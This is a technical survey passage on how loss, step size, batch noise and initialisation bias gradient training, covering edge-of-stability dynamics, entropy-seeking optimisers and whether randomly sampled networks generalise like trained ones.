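The loss, the step size, the noise from small batches, and the starting weights all affect which solution gradient training reaches. The effect of the loss is the best understood. On data that a linear classifier can separate, the logistic loss turns the classifier towards the solution with the largest margin. Large steps and noisy gradients keep training out of sharply curved regions, though the proofs cover only simple models or short stretches of training. None of these mechanisms maximises local entropy, so researchers have also designed training methods that aim for regions dense with solutions.

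### The loss and the margin

For a linear classifier, let z be an example's label times its weighted sum, which is positive if the classifier is right. The logistic loss on that example is ln(1 + e^−z). This loss falls as z grows but never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps lengthening the weight vector after the classifier fits all the data. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the vector's direction converges to that of the maximum-margin solution, although the loss contains no term for the margin. The proof covers every linearly separable data set, every starting point and every fixed step size below a certain limit.

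The examples closest to the decision boundary cause this. Each example pulls the weights towards its own input, multiplied by its label, with a strength of about e^−z. If one example has z = 5 and another has z = 8, the first pulls about 20 times as hard. Once the weights have doubled in length, these values become 10 and 16, and the first pulls about 400 times as hard. Late in training, nearly all of the gradient comes from the examples with the smallest margin, so the weights turn in a direction that increases that margin.

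The weight vector turns toward the maximum-margin direction very slowly. After t steps the loss is roughly proportional to 1/t, but for almost all data sets the distance to that direction shrinks only as 1/ln t. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore makes the loss about a thousand times smaller but only halves the distance. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why further training can improve predictions when the training loss is already tiny.

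The solution also depends on the optimiser. Adam, which adjusts the step size of each weight separately, has a different bias from gradient descent. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, also maximises a margin if its steps are small enough, but this margin is relative to the sum of the weights' absolute values instead of the length of the weight vector.

The results for deep networks are weaker. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) studies networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property. Once the training loss is low enough, a smoothed version of the margin keeps growing and converges to the margin at a point that meets the first-order conditions for a maximum. Such a point need not have the largest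 possible margin. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the result to networks that have the scaling property only approximately, and *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends it to other optimisers. Both rely on the same first-order conditions.

### Step size and stability

Near a minimum with curvature c, gradient descent with step size s multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − sc at each step. With s = 0.1 and c = 15, the factor is −0.5, so the weight overshoots but the error halves. With c = 25, the factor is −1.5, and an error of 0.001 grows to more than 1 in 18 steps. Gradient descent therefore leaves minima where sc is above 2, which here means a curvature above 20. With many weights, the condition applies to the sharpness, the curvature in the most curved direction. The condition is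 exact for quadratic losses and describes behaviour close to other smooth minima. Momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, changes the limit. The most common form, at a typical setting of 0.9, would raise it to 38 in this example.

The two-weight loss (ab − 1)² from the previous section illustrates this condition. Its sharpness at a minimum is 2(a² + b²). With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent can stay at the minimum a = b = 1 but leaves the one at a = 10, b = 0.1. Both minima compute the same function, so the condition directly restricts the weights but not the function.

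In this example, the instability leads to flatter minima. Each step multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − 4s²r², where r = ab − 1 is the current error, so moderate oscillations make the two weights more equal in size. If training starts at a = 4, b = 0.26, next to a minimum with sharpness 32, the error grows for seven steps, and then the weights converge to a minimum with sharpness of about 4.8.

### The edge of stability

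Larger networks usually stay close to the stability limit. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained a network with two hidden layers on 5,000 small colour photographs, using all the examples at every step. With a step size of 0.01, the sharpness rose to the limit of 200. The weights then began to oscillate, and about 215 steps later the training loss jumped. But training didn't diverge. The loss kept falling unevenly, while the sharpness stayed near 200. When they reduced the step size, raising the limit to 300, the sharpness immediately started rising again.

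Gradient descent therefore tends to move towards sharper regions, and a large step size limits how sharp a region it can reach. In a larger image network trained with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to about 2,228. Cohen and colleagues found that this rise is smaller in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, and they could not explain it. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually falls again at the end of training because the loss flattens as margins grow. On a well-fitted example with margin z, the curvature of the logistic loss is about e^−z.

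Damian and colleagues explained why training doesn't diverge in *Self-Stabilization* (2022). If the weights are displaced by x along the sharpest direction, the gradient has three main parts:

gradient at the centre + x × sharpness × sharpest direction + (x²/2) × gradient of the sharpness.

As the weights oscillate, x changes sign at every step, so the second part averages out. The third part contains x², which is always positive, so it keeps pushing the weights towards lower sharpness. Damian and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, gradient descent approximately follows a path that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness within the limit. Their analysis assumes that only one direction is unstable.

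Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, extended this to many unstable directions by describing the average path and ignoring the individual oscillations. Their derivation is informal, but it accurately predicted long training runs of practical networks. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, instead constructed a simple function and proved that training on it from a large region of starting points ends just below the limit.

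These explanations concern what happens near the limit. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, asks why training gets there at all. One step of gradient descent with length d lowers the loss by d²(2/s − c)/2, where c is now a weighted average of the curvature along the step. Adding up all the steps gives

average curvature = 2/s − 2 × (total fall in loss) / (sum of squared step lengths),

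where longer steps count more in the average. For example, let the step size be 0.1 and the total fall in loss be 2. If the squared step lengths add up to 1, the average curvature is 16, and if they add up to 100, it is 19.96. The average must therefore approach the limit of 20 if the weights keep moving, wherever they started. This is exact for any smooth loss, but it says little about runs in which the steps shrink quickly, and it doesn't explain why the weights keep moving.

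Work from mid-2026 refines these results. *Edge Flow* (2026) reproduces the jumps in the loss with a continuous-time model, but notes that the overall course of training is still hard to analyse. *The Road Taken* (2026) reports that the usual stability limits are off by amounts that depend on the optimiser, and proposes a correction. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), the sharpness rises only if it starts below the level at which training would stabilise it and if the effective step size leaves room for it to rise.

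### Noise from small batches

The small random batches in SGD add noise to the gradient. The sharpness then settles below 2/s, and lower still with smaller batches. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain this by extending the analysis of Damian and colleagues.

Let g be the rate at which training would increase the sharpness, and let k measure how strongly oscillations reduce it. The two effects balance when the mean squared oscillation is 2g/k. With full batches, only instability can sustain an oscillation of this size, so the sharpness has to stay at the limit. With small batches, noise supplies part of the oscillation. If the noise along the sharpest direction has variance v, the sharpness settles below the limit by about

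s k v / (4g).

Halving the batch size roughly doubles v, so it should also double this gap. Liao and colleagues report that the formula agreed with measurements on several kinds of image network. Their proof assumes a single direction near the limit, bounded higher derivatives and a limited number of steps. They also treat the oscillation and the sharpness as independent to derive the formula.

Noise can also matter when the loss is close to zero. Suppose we train the two-weight model with small random errors in the label, so that r never settles at zero. With a step size of 0.01 and an average r² of 0.25, the difference a² − b² shrinks by about 63% in 10,000 steps. The weights drift along the curve ab = 1 towards a = b = 1, where the loss is flattest.

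In a model with many inputs, flatter solutions can also be simpler. Suppose each input has its own pair of weights, a and b, whose product ab determines that input's effect on the output. If all inputs have the same variance and the weights in each pair are equal in size, the total curvature is proportional to the sum of the absolute products. Solutions with low curvature then tend to use only a few of the inputs.

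The drift caused by SGD's noise depends on errors in the labels. When a network trained with squared loss fits every example perfectly, the gradient of each batch is zero, so the noise disappears and the drift stops. Cohen and colleagues (2024) note that existing descriptions of SGD's average path hold only in limiting cases, such as very small steps, and only when the loss is already near zero. These results don't establish that SGD samples solutions at random.

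### Starting weights and weight decay

Training can't change a weight that never affects the training loss. Suppose a linear model with squared loss has two weights and a single training input (1, 0) with a target of 1. Gradient descent moves the first weight to 1, but the second keeps its starting value, say 0.7. On the new input (1, 2), the model outputs 2.4, of which 1.4 comes from the second weight's starting value. In a linear model with 1,000 weights and 200 training examples, the weights keep their starting values along at least 800 independent directions in weight space.

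If all the weights start at zero, gradient descent on this kind of problem finds the solution with the shortest weight vector. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares this with the maximum-margin result because each identifies one solution among infinitely many. If the starting weights are instead independent Gaussian numbers, the trained weights have exactly the same distribution as a random draw from the solutions under the same Gaussian prior. Training then finds typical solutions for that prior, with no bias towards dense regions.

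Weight decay removes the effect of the starting values by shrinking every weight slightly at each step. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, the second weight in the example falls from 0.7 to about 0.26 in 1,000 steps and eventually to zero. Weight decay also makes the fit slightly worse, because the first weight settles at about 0.99 instead of 1.

With logistic loss, the starting values gradually stop mattering even without weight decay. The second weight remains at 0.7, but the first keeps growing. With a step size of 1, the direction of the weights is about 5.8 degrees from the maximum-margin direction after 1,000 steps and 2.9 degrees after a million.

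In networks with several layers, the starting weights also affect directions that the data do constrain. In the two-weight model, very small steps leave a² − b² almost unchanged, so the start determines which minimum training reaches. A balanced start leads to the flattest one. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (Mulayoff and Michaeli, 2020) proves a similar result for linear residual networks, in which each layer adds a linear correction to its input. With squared loss and all corrections starting at zero, training always converges to the flattest minima. The proof doesn't cover networks with nonlinear units, although experiments suggest that their flat minima have similar properties.

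### Entropy-SGD

Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues (2016), in *Entropy-SGD*, replaced the training loss L with a version of local entropy for continuous weights:

F(w) = ln ∫ exp( −L(w′) − (γ/2)‖w − w′‖² ) dw′.

F(w) is large if many weight settings w′ near w have a low loss, and a larger γ shrinks the neighbourhood that counts as near. Suppose a one-dimensional loss has two valleys, with curvatures 1 and 100. At γ = 1, F is higher at the bottom of the wide valley even if the loss there is up to 1.96 higher than at the bottom of the narrow one. At γ = 1,000, the wide valley's advantage offsets a loss difference of only 0.05. Starting with a small γ and increasing it therefore guides the search first to a wide region and then to a low loss within it.

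The gradient of F points from w towards the average of w′ under the weighting inside the integral. Entropy-SGD estimates this average with two nested loops:

1. Make a copy w′ of the current weights w.
2. Move the copy by 5 to 20 steps of SGD, with a pull back towards w and a little added noise, and keep a running average of its positions.
3. Move w towards this average.
4. Increase γ slightly and return to step 1.

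Entropy-SGD's first results were modest. Its test error on small colour photographs was 7.81%, against 7.71% for ordinary SGD. On handwritten digits it beat Adam by 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points. It did somewhat better at predicting text, where it also needed about half as many passes through the data. Chaudhari and colleagues derived a bound on the test error that favours their method, but the derivation assumes the loss has no directions of nearly zero curvature. They call this unrealistic, since about 94% of the directions in one of their own trained networks were almost flat.

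### Replicated SGD

Replicated SGD applies the method of coupled copies from the binary perceptron to continuous weights. It trains y copies of the network together and minimises

Σ L(w_a) + (γ/2) Σ ‖w_a − w̄‖²,

where w_a are the weights of copy a and w̄ is the average over all copies. Each copy takes a few ordinary SGD steps, and then all of them move towards the average. As in the perceptron, the attraction γ strengthens during training, here by a factor of 10,000, until the copies merge into a single solution.

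*Entropic Gradient Descent Algorithms and Wide Flat Minima* (Pittorino, Lucibello and colleagues, 2021) tested both methods on larger image networks, using three copies for replicated SGD. The table gives some of the test errors. In the last column, each copy used as much data as ordinary SGD, so training took three times as much computation.

| Network and images | Ordinary SGD | Replicated SGD | Entropy-SGD | Replicated SGD, triple computation |
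|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 13.1% | 12.4% | 12.1% | 11.8% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 5.3% |
| PyramidNet, CIFAR-10 | 2.1% | 2.2% | Not tested | 1.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-100 | 20.5% | 20.6% | 20.1% | 19.5% |
| ResNet-50, Tiny ImageNet | 45.2% | 41.5% | 41.7% | 39.2% |

With equal computation, the gains range from zero to almost four percentage points and are largest where ordinary SGD did worst. The last column shows clearer gains, but some of them may come from the extra computation. In the networks where Pittorino and colleagues measured flatness, adding random noise to the weights raised training error less for both methods' solutions than for those found by ordinary SGD.

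It is less certain that Entropy-SGD works by measuring volume. The noise added in its inner loop corresponded to a temperature of only about 5 × 10⁻⁹. Apart from batch noise, the copy mostly moves downhill to a point of low loss near w and hardly samples the surrounding region. Pittorino and colleagues point out that without the added noise, the method approximates a standard optimisation step that balances lower loss against distance from w.

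### Which mechanisms favour high local entropy?

Of the properties that gradient training favours, a large margin is the one most closely tied to dense regions of solutions, at least in perceptrons. Those regions form around high-margin solutions, so training with a loss that keeps increasing the margin also leads towards them. For deep networks, nobody has proved either that gradient descent reaches the largest margin or that the solution with the largest margin has the most other solutions around it.

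The stability condition is a much poorer match because it depends only on the direction of highest curvature, whereas local entropy depends on every direction. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights and two minima. The first has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0.1 in the other 999, and the second has a curvature of 10 in every direction. The region of low loss around the first minimum has about 10^998 times as much volume, but with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent leaves the first minimum and can stay at the second. Mini-batch noise lowers the sharpness further, and in the analysis of Liao and colleagues it does so through that same direction. The drift caused by noisy labels in the two-weight model is closer to a preference for volume, because it continues after the model has fitted the data.

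Starting weights can favour flat minima in deeper networks, but only if they are suitably balanced. In linear regression, they don't create a preference for dense regions. Weight decay changes the prior by favouring short weight vectors. This is different from favouring dense regions, but Malatesta cites work in which penalising large weights led to wider minima.

Pittorino and colleagues measured the combined effect in a committee machine with 784 inputs and nine hidden units, trained to distinguish dresses from coats in 500 small images. They ran each algorithm 50 times and estimated the local entropy around every solution with belief propagation. SGD that stopped at the first perfect fit found the solutions with the lowest local entropy. A slower version, which gradually increased the scale of the weights and continued until the loss was below 10⁻⁷, found denser regions. Entropy-SGD and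 replicated SGD, which are designed to find dense regions, found denser ones still. The test errors fell in the same order. Ordinary SGD with cross-entropy loss can therefore move towards dense regions, but how far it gets depends on the training schedule.

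## Do networks drawn at random from the solutions perform like trained ones?

Randomly drawn solutions perform like trained ones in some small networks, but clearly worse in others. With continuous weights, random networks with a low training loss often match or beat trained ones. With binary weights, random solutions predict new data worse than trained ones, although the difference in accuracy shrinks as the training set grows. Theorems guarantee that most solutions predict well if a much smaller network could have produced the labels, but they don't rule out that training does better.

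### The volume hypothesis

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2022), Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, that networks which predict well fill most of the volume of weight space where the loss is low. If so, any search that reaches a low loss without favouring bad solutions would probably end at a good one. The architecture would then explain most of the success of deep networks, and the biases of gradient descent would matter much less.

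The hypothesis has several versions. In the strongest, which Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, describe, training draws weights w with a probability density proportional to

ρ(w) e^(−L(w)),

where ρ is the prior and L is the loss. They think this is probably false for real networks. Gradient training would need an unrealistically long time to explore the whole space, and it doesn't spread out within a single valley of the loss as the formula requires. They find it more plausible that the formula holds only between valleys, so that a valley with 1,000 times the prior volume attracts training 1,000 times as often.

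The volume around one solution also differs from the total volume of all solutions of its kind. Fan and colleagues point out that many small minima can together hold most of the volume. For example, a million regions of volume 1 have a greater total volume than a single region of volume 1,000. Finding that the region around one trained network is narrow is therefore not enough to refute the hypothesis.

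Whether a network predicts well depends on the test data, which in every experiment in this section come from the same distribution as the training data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, argue that volume can't be a basic explanation because a different test distribution can change which solutions count as good, even when the training data and the solutions stay fixed. They prefer an explanation that starts from the tendency of random weights to produce simple functions.

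### Guess and Check

As the previous section explained, gradient descent in linear regression with Gaussian starting weights gives an exact random draw from the solutions. Mingard and colleagues found in *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler?* (2021) that SGD behaved much like random sampling in deep networks. But Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues note in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) that this work modelled random solutions as Gaussian processes, which usually requires infinitely wide networks.

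Chiang and colleagues sampled finite networks directly with a procedure they called Guess and Check. It draws all the weights from a prior, checks whether the network fits the training data, and repeats until one does. The result is an exact draw from the solutions under that prior. In their small experiments, the sampled networks predicted new data about as well as networks trained with SGD.

Guess and Check becomes too slow as the number of training examples grows. If a random network picked each label independently and uniformly, fitting 32 examples with two classes would take about 4 billion draws on average, and fitting 30 examples with ten classes would take about 10^30. The outputs of random networks are actually correlated, which changes these numbers, but the method still can't handle more than a few dozen examples.

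Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison with two classes and up to 32 training examples. They trained networks with SGD on batches of two examples for 60 passes through the data, without weight decay or data augmentation, and kept only those that fitted every example. According to Pakman and colleagues, the SGD networks predicted better than those drawn at random by Guess and Check, and making the networks wider helped SGD but not Guess and Check. Peleg and Hein attributed the earlier agreement to how Chiang and colleagues had initialised the networks and normalised the loss.

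### Counting solutions with a Wang-Landau walk

To study larger training sets, researchers turned to an algorithm that the physicists Wang and Landau published in 2001. Pakman and colleagues used it to estimate g(A, Q), the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. An ordinary random walk through weight space would spend almost all its time among the most common settings. A walk that favours each pair (A, Q) in inverse proportion to g(A, Q) would visit all pairs equally often. Since g is unknown at the start, the algorithm estimates it along the way:

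1. Set g to 1 for every pair (A, Q), start an empty histogram of visits, and set a factor f to e, about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and measure the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or with certainty if this ratio is above 1.
4. Multiply g for the current pair by f and add one visit to the histogram.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the least visited pair has at least about 80% of the average number of visits. Then empty the histogram and replace f with its square root.
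6. Return to step 2, and stop when f is very close to 1.

If the current estimates are 1,000 for one pair and 10 for another, the walk accepts every proposed move from the first to the second but only one in 100 of the moves back. Each visit raises the estimate for the current pair and makes a return less likely, until the estimates are proportional to the true numbers. The estimates reach roughly the right proportions quickly when f is large, and reducing f then makes them more accurate. Pakman and colleagues reduced ln f from 1 to about 0.000008 by taking the square root of f 17 times.

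The estimates give only ratios, but these are enough to find the most common test accuracy among the solutions. The walk uses the test labels, so it can measure how well random solutions predict but can't be used to train networks.

Pakman and colleagues ran several walks at once, each covering part of the range of accuracies, and swapped weight settings between walks whose ranges overlapped. The longest run took 645 hours. To keep the computation feasible, they considered only networks with at most five training errors and with test accuracies in a window about ten percentage points wide. They placed the window around the peak they had found in trial runs, so they could have missed a second peak far outside it.

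### Continuous weights

*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) applied the algorithm to small ReLU networks that had to separate two interleaved spirals of points, with 40 points in the training set. Zhang limited each weight to a fixed range so that the total volume was finite, then compared trained networks with the average over all weight settings with the same training loss. The random networks had a test accuracy of 83% to 87%, compared with 71% to 78% for the trained ones.

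Zhang trained with Adam on all the data at once. Extending training from 2,000 to 5,000 steps raised test accuracy by two to four points, so some of the difference may come from stopping too early.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, studied larger networks and tuned the learning rate and batch size of the trained ones. They treated the weights as the positions of particles and used gradients to move them all together, instead of changing one weight at a time. The gradients require a differentiable measure of test accuracy, so they used a smooth approximation. At each level of training loss, they compared networks trained with SGD to typical networks, which are those at the peak of the entropy.

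| Task | Training examples | Weights | Examples per weight | Typical networks compared with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two spirals | 40 | 116 (smallest network) | 0.34 | Much better |
| House prices | 730 | 6,661 | 0.11 | Lower test loss |
| Handwritten digits | 250 | 362 | 0.69 | About 76% against 68% accuracy at a training loss of 0.04 |
| Polymer properties from text | About 450 | 38,501 | 0.01 | Slightly better or equal |

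For the polymer task, they sampled only the final layers of a language model and kept the rest fixed. They also tested a ten-layer network with 43,604 weights on photographs of deer and frogs. Typical networks again did better, although this simulation was shorter.

A separate test on the digits supports these results. Yang and colleagues simulated the particles at a low fixed temperature, using only the training loss to move them. Test accuracy rose slowly towards the predicted 76%. It also rose when they compared only moments with a training loss between 0.040 and 0.041, so the fall in training loss can't explain all of the improvement.

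The advantage of typical networks shrank as the networks got wider. On a regression version of the spiral task with 250 training examples, Yang and colleagues increased the width from 30 to 1,000 units, which raised the number of weights from 1,051 to more than a million. The advantage had disappeared at the largest width. They compared against Adam there because SGD did much worse. On house prices, the advantage had almost disappeared at a width of 100.

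*Is grokking a computational glass relaxation?* (2025), by members of the same group, later applied this method to grokking, the delayed rise in test accuracy described earlier. It compared the fast memorisation of the training data to cooling a liquid so quickly that it becomes glass, and the later improvement to the glass slowly relaxing. In small transformers trained on arithmetic, the networks that predicted well had much higher entropy than those that had only memorised the training data, and no entropy barrier separated the two kinds of network. Fan and colleagues, by contrast, found that the volume around a single network shrank during grokking. Both results can be right if solutions that predict well are spread across a great many small regions.

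### Binary weights

Pakman and colleagues tested three convolutional networks with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. The training sets had 30, 300 or 600 images of digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST), divided equally among ten classes. They trained the networks with Adam and a method for binary weights, using either the full training set or a small batch at each step. The table shows the trained networks' lead over a typical solution in percentage points.

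| Images and network | Full batch: 30 / 300 / 600 examples | Small batches: 30 / 300 / 600 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, base | 30.2 / 16.6 / 13.5 | 27.4 / 11.7 / 6.7 |
| Digits, deeper | 25.7 / 8.3 / 12.6 | 16.7 / 6.5 / 7.1 |
| Digits, wider | 28.6 / 15.4 / 11.9 | 27.1 / 14.9 / 10.2 |
| Clothing, base | 27.1 / 14.4 / 9.1 | 24.6 / 7.3 / 8.4 |
| Clothing, deeper | 21.2 / 11.3 / 5.4 | 17.5 / 6.1 / 6.8 |
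| Clothing, wider | 27.8 / 15.5 / 11.5 | 25.6 / 14.9 / 11.7 |

The gap to full-batch training fell from 21–30 points at 30 examples to 5–14 points at 600, with most of the fall before 300 examples. Between 300 and 600 examples, the gap to small-batch training grew in three of the six cases, but only by about one point. That is much less than the variation between training runs, so the small-batch results don't show a clear trend in that range.

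Whether the gap is closing depends on how one measures it. With 30 training examples, the base network's typical solution made 1.7 times as many test errors on the digits as full-batch training did, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. This ratio also rose for the other two networks on digits, but fell for all three on clothing. In all six cases, full-batch training with 300 examples was more accurate than a typical solution with 600.

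The factor of 2.2 suggests that real digits are not labelled as a random network would label them. If the labels came from a network drawn from the flat measure, the teacher-student argument would apply, and no learning method could on average make fewer than half as many errors as a typical solution. Full-batch training made fewer than half as many with both the base and the wider network. The margin is small, and each figure for typical solutions comes from a single estimate, but the results suggest that training favours solutions better suited to digits than those typical of the flat measure.

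The solutions' test accuracies also became more similar as data were added. The number of solutions fell more steeply on either side of the most common accuracy with 600 examples than with 30. More data therefore makes the accuracy of a single random draw more predictable, though not necessarily as high as a trained network's.

### Why the experiments disagree

Differences in training set size can't fully explain the conflicting results. Pakman and colleagues attribute the conflict to these differences, as Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples and Yang and colleagues used more. But results also conflict when the sizes are similar. With 250 digits, Yang and colleagues found typical networks about eight points ahead of SGD-trained ones, while with 300 digits, Pakman and colleagues found trained networks between 6 and 17 points ahead of typical ones.

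The number of examples per weight differs far more between the two studies, at about 0.7 for the digits in the first and at most 0.008 in the second. This ratio would also explain why typical networks lost their advantage as Yang and colleagues widened the networks. However, when Pakman and colleagues roughly doubled the number of weights in their base network, the gap to full-batch training shrank slightly on digits and grew slightly on clothing. The ratio is therefore probably only part of the explanation.

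The two studies also counted different sets of networks. Pakman and colleagues counted every network with no training errors, even if many examples were barely on the correct side of the decision boundary. Yang and colleagues fixed the training loss, which is a stricter condition for classification. An example exactly at the boundary contributes at least 0.69 to the cross-entropy loss, so at an average loss of 0.04, at most 14 of the 250 digits can be that close.

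In the perceptron models, typical solutions predict better when the problem requires a larger margin. The sampled networks of Yang and colleagues may have benefited from the same effect, because their weights couldn't grow without limit to reduce the loss. They would then be typical solutions of a harder problem, but rare among all the networks that classify the training data correctly.

### When theory guarantees good random solutions

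Buzaglo and colleagues proved that most solutions predict well if the student network has a high enough prior probability, p, of being equivalent to the teacher. A network equivalent to the teacher always fits the data, so Guess and Check needs at most about 1/p draws. A network with a test error above ε fits N random examples with probability less than e^(−εN), so the expected number of such networks that fit among 1/p draws is below e^(−εN)/p. This number is small once N is well above ln(1/p)/ε.

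The full theorem allows for the random number of draws. If N is greater than

[ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε,

a random solution has a test error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The result holds for every input distribution, provided the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs.

The probability p can be much higher than one might expect because many weight settings compute the same function. Suppose a student has 20 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output, with no bias terms, and each of its 2,100 weights is −1, 0 or 1. The teacher has the same structure but only three hidden units. The student computes the teacher's function if three of its hidden units have the same weights as the teacher's three and the other 97 have outgoing weights of zero. This fixes 60 incoming and 100 outgoing weights, and each of the remaining 1,940 can take any of the three values.

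The probability p is therefore at least 3^−160, and ln(1/p) is at most about 176. About 1,870 examples are enough for a test error below 10% with 95% probability. If the student had to match all 2,100 of the teacher's weights, the formula would require about 23,200 examples. The theorem also implies that, for nearly every training set of 3,000 examples, at most about one solution in 500 million has a test error above 10%.

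Each extra hidden unit in this student adds one outgoing weight that must be zero, which raises the number of examples required by about 11. In deeper networks, each extra unit raises it by more, because the unit has many outgoing weights that must all be zero. Buzaglo and colleagues show that giving every unit its own scale parameter largely solves this problem, since setting the scale to zero switches off the whole unit.

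No one knows whether such small teachers exist for real data. The image classifier ResNet-18 has a test error of 30% on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. For that error, the bound would require a teacher with about 241,000 weights that makes no errors. Buzaglo and colleagues say they can't check whether one exists.

### Wide networks and exact answers

Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied matrix factorisation, in which the network's weights are matrices whose product must be recovered from limited measurements. They proved that Guess and Check gets worse as the matrices become wider, and can do worse than gradient descent, but improves with depth.

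Filling in the missing entries of a matrix shows why width can hurt performance. If the matrix is the product of two random matrices with a very wide layer between them, each entry is a sum of many independent terms. As the width goes to infinity, the entries become independent Gaussian numbers, so the known entries can't help predict the missing ones. The table below compares this result with the experiments on typical solutions.

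| Study | Effect of width on random solutions | Effect of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, spirals | Worse | Better |
| Peleg and Hein, two-class tasks | No improvement | Worse overall |
| Alexander and colleagues, matrix factorisation | Worse | Better |
| Pakman and colleagues, binary weights | Better in five of six cases | Mixed |

The results conflict, so neither width nor depth has a general effect on random solutions. *Deep lifts* (2026) also examines learning without gradients, in networks that generalise "even with the dumbest optimizer".

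*Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi, 2025) proves that, in regression, the test error of a random solution can become exactly zero with a finite number of examples. Each example gives an equation that the weights must satisfy, which normally removes one dimension from the set of solutions. With D weights and n examples, the set of solutions that differ from the teacher has at most D − n dimensions.

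The weight settings equivalent to the teacher satisfy every equation, so the dimension of the set they form, T, never falls. Once n exceeds D − T, the wrong solutions have fewer dimensions than the right ones, so a random draw has zero probability of picking a wrong one, just as a curve has zero area.

A student with 20 inputs, 100 hidden units and bias terms has D = 2,201 parameters. If the teacher has three hidden units, the theorem guarantees zero error from 165 examples. Such precision requires strong assumptions: the labels contain no noise, the network fits them exactly, and its activation function is smooth in a sense that excludes ReLU. The argument also doesn't carry over directly to classification, because a class label only restricts the output to one side of a boundary and removes no dimensions.

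Yoshida and colleagues found results consistent with the theorem when they used Guess and Check on deep networks without nonlinear units. For a larger network on handwritten digits, they had to generate most of their "random" solutions with Adam, so their main experiment on digits is evidence about trained solutions. They report similar results for a search method that doesn't use gradients.

### Measuring the volume around one network

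Scherlis and Belrose estimate the probability that random initial weights already behave like a particular trained network. They count a weight setting as equivalent if its output probabilities differ from the trained network's by at most 0.01 nats on average (a nat is a unit of information), and if every weight setting on the straight line between the two also stays within this limit. Like Fan and colleagues, they move away from the trained weights in many random directions. In each direction, they find the distance r at which the outputs cross the limit. They then calculate the volume of the region of equivalent weights from the average of r^n, where n is the number of weights.

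The averaging causes serious errors. In a network with 1,000 weights, a direction that is 5% longer than another counts for about 10^21 times as much. A few very long directions can hold nearly all the volume, and random sampling almost always misses them. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample flatter directions more often, using curvature information that Adam collects during training, and correct for this in the average. This raises the estimates and makes them more accurate, but they can still be far too low.

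For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated a probability of about one in 10^360,000,000. The estimated volume shrank throughout training. They also trained image classifiers with 3.4 million weights. For some of these, they added a loss term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. By the end of training, these "poisoned" networks predicted worse than normal ones and had smaller volumes, as the volume hypothesis would suggest, but for much of training their volumes were larger.

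Fan and colleagues found that training on more correctly labelled images also reduces volume, even though it improves test accuracy. Both the poisoned networks and those trained on more data had to satisfy extra constraints, so volume may mainly reflect how much information a network has learned, useful or not. Scherlis and Belrose similarly describe volume as a measure of a network's complexity.

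Their method is related to the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes how the volume around a minimum shrinks as the allowed increase in loss, c, gets smaller. For small c, the volume is roughly proportional to c^λ, so reducing c by a factor of 100 divides the volume by about 10,000 if λ is 2 and by about a million if λ is 3. λ is half the number of weights if the loss curves upwards in every direction, and can be much smaller if some directions are flat. Neither measure includes the number of similar regions elsewhere, so neither can be used on its own to test the claim about total volume.

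### How the results fit the perceptron theory

In the binary networks of Pakman and colleagues, as in the perceptron models, trained solutions predict better than typical ones. The closest match to these networks is the random-features model with a very large student, where most of the learning algorithms found solutions that predicted much better than typical ones.

But isolation probably doesn't explain the difference in the binary networks, because they had so few examples for their size. In a binary perceptron with 76,000 weights and 600 examples, flipping one weight of a typical solution causes about 1.4 errors on average, and about a quarter of flips cause none. With 30 examples, 93% cause none. These numbers of weights and examples are far from the limit in which typical solutions have no close neighbours, though convolutional networks may behave differently.

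The perceptron theory suggests that typical solutions also have higher error because each has an individual part, which averaging over solutions removes. Pakman, Yang and their colleagues report the accuracies of single typical networks. A majority vote over many random solutions might do considerably better, as it does in the perceptron.

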